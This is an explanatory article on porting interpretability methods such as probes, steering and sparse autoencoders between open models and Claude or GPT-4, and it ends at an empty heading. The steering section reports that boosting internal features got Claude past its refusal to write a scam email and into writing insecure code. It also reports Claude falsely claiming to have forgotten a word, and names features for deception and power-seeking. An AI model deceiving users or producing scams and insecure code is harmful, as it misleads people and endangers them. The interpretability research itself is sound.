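# Porting interpretability methods between open models and proprietary frontier models

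## What moves when an interpretability method is ported?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its answers. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, most of this work starts by recording the numbers a model produces while it processes text. This requires access to the model's weights, the parameters (often billions of them) set during training. Some developers publish their weights, as Google does for its Gemma models, Meta for Llama and Alibaba for Qwen. Anyone can download these open-weight models ("open models") and study their internals. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini are proprietary models, which means that only the developer holds the weights.

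Several well-known interpretability results come from companies studying their own proprietary models, while most outside researchers work on open models, which are usually much smaller. To port a method is to apply it to a model other than the one it was developed on. Researchers port methods in both directions, and they can easily be vague about what exactly they transferred.

### Activations, attention and MLPs

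A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The model is usually a transformer, which is a stack of layers. At every token, it maintains a long list of numbers, or vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for the token. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector's length, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

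A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. In the phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge", for example, attention can add information about "Golden" to the vector at "Bridge". The MLP processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

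An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. The methods in question read activations. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations differ for every input.

### Concepts as directions

A raw activation is several thousand unlabelled numbers. To the extent that researchers can read it, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A fixed vector v of length one represents that direction. To measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation x, researchers multiply x and v number by number and add up the results (the dot product, x·v). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to a set of sliders, one for each direction, which the model adjusts as it processes an input.

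A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without some property, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights form a vector, which is the candidate direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) did this for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, using template movie reviews with the adjectives swapped. They also tried four other ways of finding a direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five results pointed roughly the same way. The cosine similarity between any two of them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. Other researchers have found a direction that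 separates true statements from false ones across topics, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

Probes can also miss information that a model represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The model had represented the board state all along, but the first probes were trained on the wrong labels. Some concepts are not represented as single directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both open models, the days of the week lie on a circle.

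### Steering and ablation

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations and watch the output.

Steering changes an activation x while the model runs, either by adding a multiple of a direction v to get x + αv, where α sets the strength, or by holding the amount along v at a chosen value. As Tigges and colleagues added larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the opening of a glowing review, the model's continuations became more hostile but mostly stayed coherent. In the famous example from Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest recorded value, the model described itself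 as the bridge.

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity. A researcher can replace a component's entire output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many texts (mean ablation), or can remove only the part of an activation x that lies along a unit vector v, which turns x into x − (x·v)v (directional ablation). When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real movie reviews.

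Ablation can also pick out directions that a look at the largest activations would miss. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and switched off the active directions one at a time. The five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" corresponded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers direction was only the 70th most active on that prompt. (They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.)

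Both tests are imperfect. Setting an activation to ten times its highest natural value puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, and Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of steering for roughly this reason. Still, if a probe finds a direction, adding it changes the output as expected, and removing it damages the matching behaviour, that is decent evidence that the model uses the direction.

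### Method, trained artefact and finding

"The method works on open models too" can mean at least three things, and it helps to have separate words for them.

The method is the procedure, such as "collect activations from these two sets of texts and train a classifier", and any code that carries it out.

A trained artefact is an object that the method produces for one particular model, such as a probe's direction or a steering vector. The most expensive artefacts in this field are dictionaries, which are lists of thousands or millions of directions called features. A network called a sparse autoencoder learns these features by rebuilding each activation from a small number of them.

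A finding is a claim about a model reached using the method and the artefact. For example, one finding is that Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that increasing its activation makes the model keep mentioning the bridge in its answers.

Methods are easy to port because a paper or a code library is enough to share them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint account by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, describe a library for tracing computations that first supported a Gemma and a Llama model and later added a Qwen model. The code is the same for all three, but somebody had to train a separate set of the components it loads for each model.

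Findings transfer in a weaker sense. A researcher can look in Gemma for something found in Claude and report whether it is there, but cannot assume that it is. Lee and colleagues note that evidence for linear representations in one model does not guarantee them in another with different training data or a different architecture. They also note that two studies can use the same name for different things. One group's "gender" direction turns "king" into "queen", while the gender feature in Claude 3 Sonnet concerns bias in sentences about nurses and other professions. Finding the king-queen direction in Llama would therefore not replicate the Claude result.

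### Why a dictionary for Claude is useless on Gemma

Artefacts hardly transfer between models at all. Suppose that Claude's residual stream had four numbers and Gemma's had three. (The real figures are far larger, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's.) The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude's dictionary might be the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). Testing for the bridge in a Gemma activation, say (2, 1, 5), would mean multiplying the two lists number by number, which is impossible because the direction's fourth number has no counterpart in the activation.

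Equal widths would not make a dictionary transferable between models. In a model with a residual stream of two numbers, for example, text about bridges might give (1, 0) and French text (0, 1). If the whole space is rotated by 90 degrees, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, text about bridges gives (0, 1) and French text gives (−1, 0). Elhage and colleagues point out that this kind of rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But a dictionary from the original version, applied to the rotated one, labels all text about bridges as French and finds nothing in French text. Training doesn't favour one orientation over another, and two separately trained models will in any case differ by much more than a rotation.

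*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates in real models are not quite as arbitrary as the theory suggests, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. This makes some coordinates unusual within a model, but it gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 to represent the same thing in two models.

A learned map can translate between the two spaces to some extent. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from two models on the same text and trained a map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from each model's residual stream to the other's. They used it to move a dictionary from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The transferred dictionary did better than a random one but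 clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because a dictionary from a narrower model can cover only part of the wider model's space. Transferred steering vectors for switching the language of the reply worked well for some languages and badly for others. Transferred dictionaries were most useful as a starting point for further training. In a pair of Pythia models, starting from one cut the computation needed for a good new dictionary by 30 to 50%.

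All of these pairs came from within one model family, with shared training data, which is about as favourable as conditions get. Training the map also requires activations from both models. Anthropic could try to train one between Claude and Gemma, but anyone else would need Anthropic to supply Claude's activations.

So in practice, porting means retraining. The researcher runs the new model over a large body of text, records its activations, trains a new dictionary, and works out what each feature responds to. The old labels don't transfer either. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, but that number doesn't identify the same feature in other dictionaries.

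### Who can run what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts outside access to AI systems into levels. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and see outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer gets. White-box access covers weights, activations and the ability to retrain. The paper's table places the kind of interpretability work described above under white-box access.

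A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI can run any published method on its own models and on open models, which it can download. An academic group can do whatever its computing budget allows on Gemma, Llama or Qwen, including publishing its dictionaries for others to test, but it can do almost none of this on Claude or GPT-4.

Readers of a paper on a proprietary model are in a similar position. Templeton and colleagues say they withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots for safety and competitive reasons. Readers can browse samples of text that activate a given feature, but they cannot run the dictionary on a new sentence to see whether the bridge feature stays inactive when it should, or repeat the ablation on a different basketball player. Publishing the dictionary alone would not fix this, because readers would also need Claude's activations to feed into it.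 The nearest thing to a public test was a demonstration that Anthropic announced in *Golden Gate Claude* the week of the paper. Anyone could chat with the steered model, which stayed online for 24 hours. Visitors could see that its answers kept returning to the bridge, but they could not check which feature Anthropic had turned up or what else had changed inside the model.

Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on a model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. That would be enough for nearly everything discussed here. When they wrote, in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of proprietary systems had involved black-box access and some documentation. If a result from Claude fails to appear in an open model, outsiders can examine only the open model, which limits how much anyone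 can conclude from the failure.

### The main crossings, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 researchers were training sparse autoencoders on very small models, including a one-layer transformer at Anthropic and the 70-million-parameter Pythia. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, while Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which map how active features influence one another on a single prompt, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues recount that several groups then rebuilt the method for open models. By 2026 researchers had also developed methods on Claude for turning activations into words and then tried them on open models.

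## Did sparse autoencoders still work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4?

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Both companies found millions of features, many of which matched concepts that a person could name. Both also reported that the features captured only part of what was in the activations. How well the method worked depends on how much the missing part matters, which is hard to measure.

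### Superposition

Looking for concepts in a model's individual neurons, the numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a web server) and Korean text.

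The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions (the numbers in each activation). A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore give thousands of concepts a direction each, but they interfere, so when one concept is present, the readings for others shift slightly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a model gains from this only if each feature is rarely active, since otherwise the interference cancels the benefit.

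Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation but has to represent three concepts. It could space them evenly around a circle, with bridges at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code at (−0.5, −0.87). French text with a strength of 2 then gives the activation (−1, 1.73). The dot product of this activation with the French direction is 2, and with each of the other two it is −1, so treating negative values as zero gives the correct strengths. But a French text about a bridge, with both concepts at strength 2, gives (1, 1.73), and the dot products with bridges and French are each 1, half the true strength. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less.

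### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy example, the three directions were known in advance, but an SAE has to learn its directions from a large collection of unlabeled activations.

It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a long list made up mostly of zeros, the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that code:

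x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is the direction for one feature, and b is a learned constant. In the toy example, with all the constants at zero, the encoder turns (−1, 1.73) into the code (0, 2, 0), and the decoder multiplies the French direction by 2 to recover the activation.

Training adjusts all of the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the collection:

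‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total feature activity multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher chooses.

Without the penalty, training would not favour a readable code. The three toy directions add up to zero, so the code (1, 3, 1) rebuilds the French activation just as well as (0, 2, 0), but it wrongly marks the bridges and code features as present. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 2.0 for (1, 3, 1) and 0.8 for (0, 2, 0), so training favours the second, which contains only French.

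The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage, in which SAEs trained with it systematically underestimate how active their features are. For example, lowering the French value from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the squared error but reduces the penalty from 0.80 to 0.72, so the total loss falls even though the reconstruction is less accurate.

λ has no correct value. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. When Cunningham and colleagues plotted one against the other, they got a smooth curve with no obvious best point. They take this as some evidence that an activation space has no single right decomposition, but say confirming it would need many more experiments.

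### Small models in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues worked with open models, mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single GPU. To test whether the features were readable, the researchers had GPT-4 describe a feature based on passages where it was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

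Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five features in one dictionary, "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the description was useless, while a feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. On average, the features scored well above random directions, single coordinates of the residual stream, and the output of two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. The researchers also ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, which mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature for words like "let's".

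About a month later, Anthropic published a similar study of its own one-layer transformer, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. These included features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and features that predicted a biology noun after the word "the". These patterns are fairly shallow, but a one-layer model has little capacity for deeper ones.

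SAEs had already shown problems in earlier work. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They also found that many features in MLP layers were dead, meaning that they were never active on any text. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score.

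Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless called the method scalable and pointed out that it needed orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether it would scale to a model that people used in practice. Larger models need larger dictionaries and more data, which might have made the method impractical. Large models might also have worked differently enough inside that the features would make no sense.

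### Training dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported results from sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the version that customers were using, which had been trained as a chat assistant. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training an autoencoder on it takes less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream also helps when a large model spreads one feature over several layers. It adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so such a feature should appear there in one piece, unless later layers finish building it.

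Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Long training runs at this size take a lot of computation, so the team needed to choose the settings in advance. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team trained many smaller SAEs with different combinations of the two and found the best combination for each amount of computation. The lowest achievable loss fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the computation reduced it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with features growing slightly faster. The team extended these curves to decide how long to train the largest SAE. Labs plan language model training in the same way, but a language model's loss measures how well it predicts, which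 is something people want. The SAE loss is only a stand-in for readable features, and the team says it has little confidence that this is the best one.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their average squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the mean. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live features out of 34 million.

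### Did the features match their labels?

A feature's label could be wrong because the feature is active where the labeled concept is absent or inactive where it is present.

To check for the first kind of mistake, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to rate about 1,000 passages for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that strongly activated a feature fitted its label very well, but weak activity was less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had hand-picked the four features for their simple meanings, so they also compared random features with random neurons, and the features were clearly easier to explain. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with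 the feature, so most of these features were not just relabelled neurons.

Templeton and colleagues could not rigorously measure how often a feature fails to activate on text that involves its concept, because that requires a fair sample of all such text. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in every language they tested.

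The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. The team calls this a cause for optimism, because an SAE that still works on inputs very different from its training data may also work in unfamiliar situations where a model behaves badly.

One of the better-tested abstract features responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on calls to a function with invalid input. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature was active on functions that perform addition, including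 functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers raised this feature while Claude was working out 1 times 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

### Steering and safety-related features

In steering experiments like the Golden Gate one, the team split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature's value in the reconstruction, and then added the error back unchanged, so that everything the SAE had failed to capture stayed in place. Interesting results required values well outside the feature's normal range, usually up to ten times its recorded maximum. Values around a hundred times the maximum produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

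The researchers looked for features related to possible harms and found many, including features for deception, seizing power, flattery, biological weapons and backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system). The backdoor feature was also active on pictures of hidden cameras. Raising a feature for insecure code made Claude write a program that reserved one byte too little memory, a classic security flaw. Claude refused to write a scam email in its normal state, but wrote one when the researchers raised a feature for scam emails.

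In one case study, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this while the word is still in its input, but Claude replied that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for honesty had the same effect. The demonstration covers only one prompt, which the researchers already knew would produce a false answer.

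Templeton and colleagues state that their work does not show any of the features to be useful for safety. The training text contains many descriptions of lying and killer robots, so it would be strange if a model had no features for them, and having a feature for lying does not mean that the model lies. When they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for producing it. They found this unnerving, but it is little evidence of how the model normally behaves.

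The researchers also ran a small comparison with a method that needs much less compute. For seven concepts, they made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one or two contrasting examples from the average on matching ones. The vector worked about as well as the feature for two concepts, but failed where the feature succeeded for the other five. One or two examples is very little data, and the researchers accept that a larger set might close the gap. They think the main advantage of a dictionary is that it can contain features nobody thought to look for, like the one for internal conflict.

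### What the Claude dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see why, they took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods) and compared how often each concept appears in text with whether it had its own feature. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

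A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. If one feature stands for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", the two together identify New York City, but anyone searching for a New York City feature wouldn't find one.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already contain. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next one and eleven in the largest. Other features in the larger dictionaries, such as a group related to earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest. So neither the number of features in a dictionary nor the number that a larger one adds is a count of the concepts in the model.

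Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' claim that training a dictionary takes little computation compared with training the model, because their claim was about finding many good features rather than all of them.

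### OpenAI's version for GPT-4

About two weeks after the Anthropic paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

The biggest change was to drop the L1 penalty. Their encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, an operation called TopK. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to get the number they want. Dropping the penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage. With k = 1, the French activation in the toy example gets its full value of 2, because there is no longer a penalty that lowers it to 1.8. But k = 1 also means that the encoder can represent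 only one of the two concepts in a French text about a bridge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed k gives a simple token the same number of features as a complicated one. Even so, TopK did best overall in their comparison with other designs, including JumpReLU, a threshold function that Google DeepMind later used for Gemma Scope.

They also largely solved the problem of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their tests. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder's directions to match the decoder's and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of features were dead in the 16-million-feature SAE, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. This suggests that dead features were an engineering problem and had little to do with the size of the language model.

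The reconstruction error was more stubborn. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of features n and the number active per token k. An error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and ln is the natural logarithm:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 128, the formula gives an error of about 0.28 with 1 million features and 0.23 with 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n, the number of features, so adding features can't bring the error below about 0.18. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor, and they suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or perhaps just noise. The fitted curve could be wrong far outside the range of the data, but if it holds, larger dictionaries will never account for all of GPT-4's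 activations at that sparsity.

For anyone moving the method between models, the most useful experiment in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained SAEs with k fixed at 32 on increasingly large language models that shared GPT-4's design. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error also fell more slowly as features were added. A dictionary size that works well on a small open model is therefore likely to be too small for a larger proprietary one.

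To measure how much the SAE's error affects GPT-4's predictions, Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations at that one layer with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The older metric compares the damage to predictions with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues prefer the first figure because zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

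That 10% means the SAE kept enough information for a competent but much weaker model. The lost information could include a good part of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. The figure doesn't identify what was lost, so researchers who want to understand a frontier model's most advanced abilities can't assume that the dictionary contains them.

### Were GPT-4's features readable?

Gao and colleagues were less enthusiastic about their features than Anthropic was about Claude's. Many features had an obvious pattern, but a large fraction of randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning. They hope better techniques and larger dictionaries will fix this.

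The two companies measured different things, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4's features were worse. Anthropic's most detailed tests covered a few selected features, and the results looked best where those features were strongly active. OpenAI's complaint is about random activations, most of which are weaker. Gao and colleagues also warn that loose labels can make features look more readable than they are. In earlier OpenAI work, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" got a high score because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where it wasn't. Such labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

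They tried several other measures of quality. In one, they assembled 61 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, and checked whether any single feature could separate the two groups. In another, run on GPT-2, they ablated features one at a time and measured how many of the model's next-token scores changed. Ablating a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. The measures generally improved as dictionaries grew. But each measure depends on a guess about what a good feature looks like, and there is no known set of correct features for GPT-4 or any other large language model to check the results against.

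Gao and colleagues chose to train their SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. They say this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

### Small and large models compared

The clearest change from the 2023 studies is what the features represent. The small models had features for apostrophes and Arabic script, while Claude 3 Sonnet had features for coding errors and internal conflict that applied across languages and sometimes to pictures. Larger models may well have more abstract features, but these studies don't isolate the effect of size.

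The response to images, for instance, can't appear in Pythia, which processes only text. A one-layer model is also an extreme case, because it has no later layers to build on what the first one computed. The dictionaries differed in size too. Bricken and colleagues had thousands of features to look through, whereas Templeton and colleagues had millions. A dictionary of the size used in 2023 might have lacked some of the rarer concepts in Claude, just as Anthropic's smallest one lacked the earthquake features. A fairer test would train similar dictionaries on small and large models with similar training data. OpenAI's series of models came close to this, but Gao and colleagues used it to compare reconstruction errors, not how abstract the features were.

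It is also unclear whether the loss of information grew or shrank with scale, because the three papers measured it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reported the rise in perplexity, Templeton and colleagues the explained variance, and Gao and colleagues the equivalent training computation, and there is no simple conversion between these measures. All three papers found a substantial loss. In OpenAI's experiments, which used the same measure throughout, larger models were harder to reconstruct.

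### What the companies released

Anthropic published browsable text samples for its features, along with its equations and main training settings, but it did not release the dictionaries. OpenAI did not release its GPT-4 dictionary either, but it provided a viewer for the features and released its training code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Outside researchers could therefore check OpenAI's training method on a model they could download, although they couldn't check the GPT-4 results.

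Researchers could also use the recipe on open models. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes TopK SAEs trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The researchers set k to 64 for both and used 2 billion tokens of public text for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama, at most a tenth of what OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 SAE.

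## What did the Gemma Scope releases give outside researchers?

In mid-2024, an outside researcher who wanted a dictionary for a modern language model usually had to train one. Training one for a single layer was affordable, but following a computation through a model takes a dictionary for every layer, and few academic groups could afford that many. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries covering every layer of two of its open Gemma 2 models. A larger set for Gemma 3 followed in December 2025.

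### The cost of covering every layer

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the project took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

Simple multiplication accounts for most of that storage. The team trained a typical SAE on activations from 8 billion tokens and stored each number in four bytes, which takes about 100 tebibytes for one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Storing activations from three locations in each of that model's 42 layers, and in each of the 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter version, takes about 17 pebibytes. The team could have deleted the activations and recomputed them for each new SAE, but it calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least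 ten times less than recomputing them once.

Training time also adds up. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPU chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Training one such dictionary for each location in the 9-billion-parameter model would therefore take the eight chips about four months. The team trained several for each location, with different numbers of active features. By contrast, the Pythia SAEs from 2023 each took less than an hour to train on one GPU.

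### What the first release contains

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B and 9B models (B stands for billion parameters). For the 27B model, they covered only the residual stream, at three layers. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. The 400 have over 30 million features in total, though many of these features probably overlap. The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, but only for the 2B model.

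Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features for a single layer, about as many as all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope's main release combined. Most Gemma Scope dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and only three layers in each of the two smaller models have a million-feature dictionary. If the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude also holds for Gemma, a 16,000-feature dictionary will lack separate features for most concepts that appear less than once in 16,000 tokens. Gemma Scope is therefore better suited to following common concepts through a model than to finding rare ones.

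### JumpReLU and its threshold

Gemma Scope uses an activation function called JumpReLU. For each feature, the encoder computes a number z, which passes through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and becomes zero otherwise:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 if z ≤ θ

Every feature has its own positive threshold, which the SAE learns during training.

JumpReLU's threshold removes weak false readings without weakening real ones. Suppose that on some French text the encoder computes 2 for the French feature and 0.3 for the bridges feature, and the 0.3 is only interference. An ordinary ReLU keeps both. Subtracting 0.3 from every bridges reading would remove the false one, but it would also lower a correct reading of 2 to 1.7 on text about bridges. A threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the correct reading at 2. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from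 token to token.

The loss also changes. In place of the total feature activity, it penalises the number of active features, written ‖f(x)‖₀:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₀

Lowering an active feature from 2 to 1.8 no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty no longer causes shrinkage. But the new penalty makes training harder. Raising the threshold slightly usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the slope that training needs to follow is zero almost everywhere. Lieberum and colleagues instead use an estimated slope based on the values of z very close to the threshold.

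Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU partly because their team's earlier work had found it slightly better than other designs at reconstructing activations for a given number of active features. The choice may not matter much for how readable the features are, since human raters gave nearly the same scores to features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design on Gemma 2 9B.

### One dictionary for the base model and the chat model

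An SAE trained on one model is normally useless on another, but SAEs trained on a base model can work on a chat model made by training that base model further. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model. This damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

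The result was weaker when the team measured unexplained variance instead. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a base-model dictionary would be adequate for many purposes but could miss the features needed to study chatbot behaviour.

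The SAEs also depend on the text used to train them. Of the types of text the team tested, the SAEs did the least damage on mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team thinks the Europarl result is probably due to the training text being mostly English.

### Gemma Scope 2

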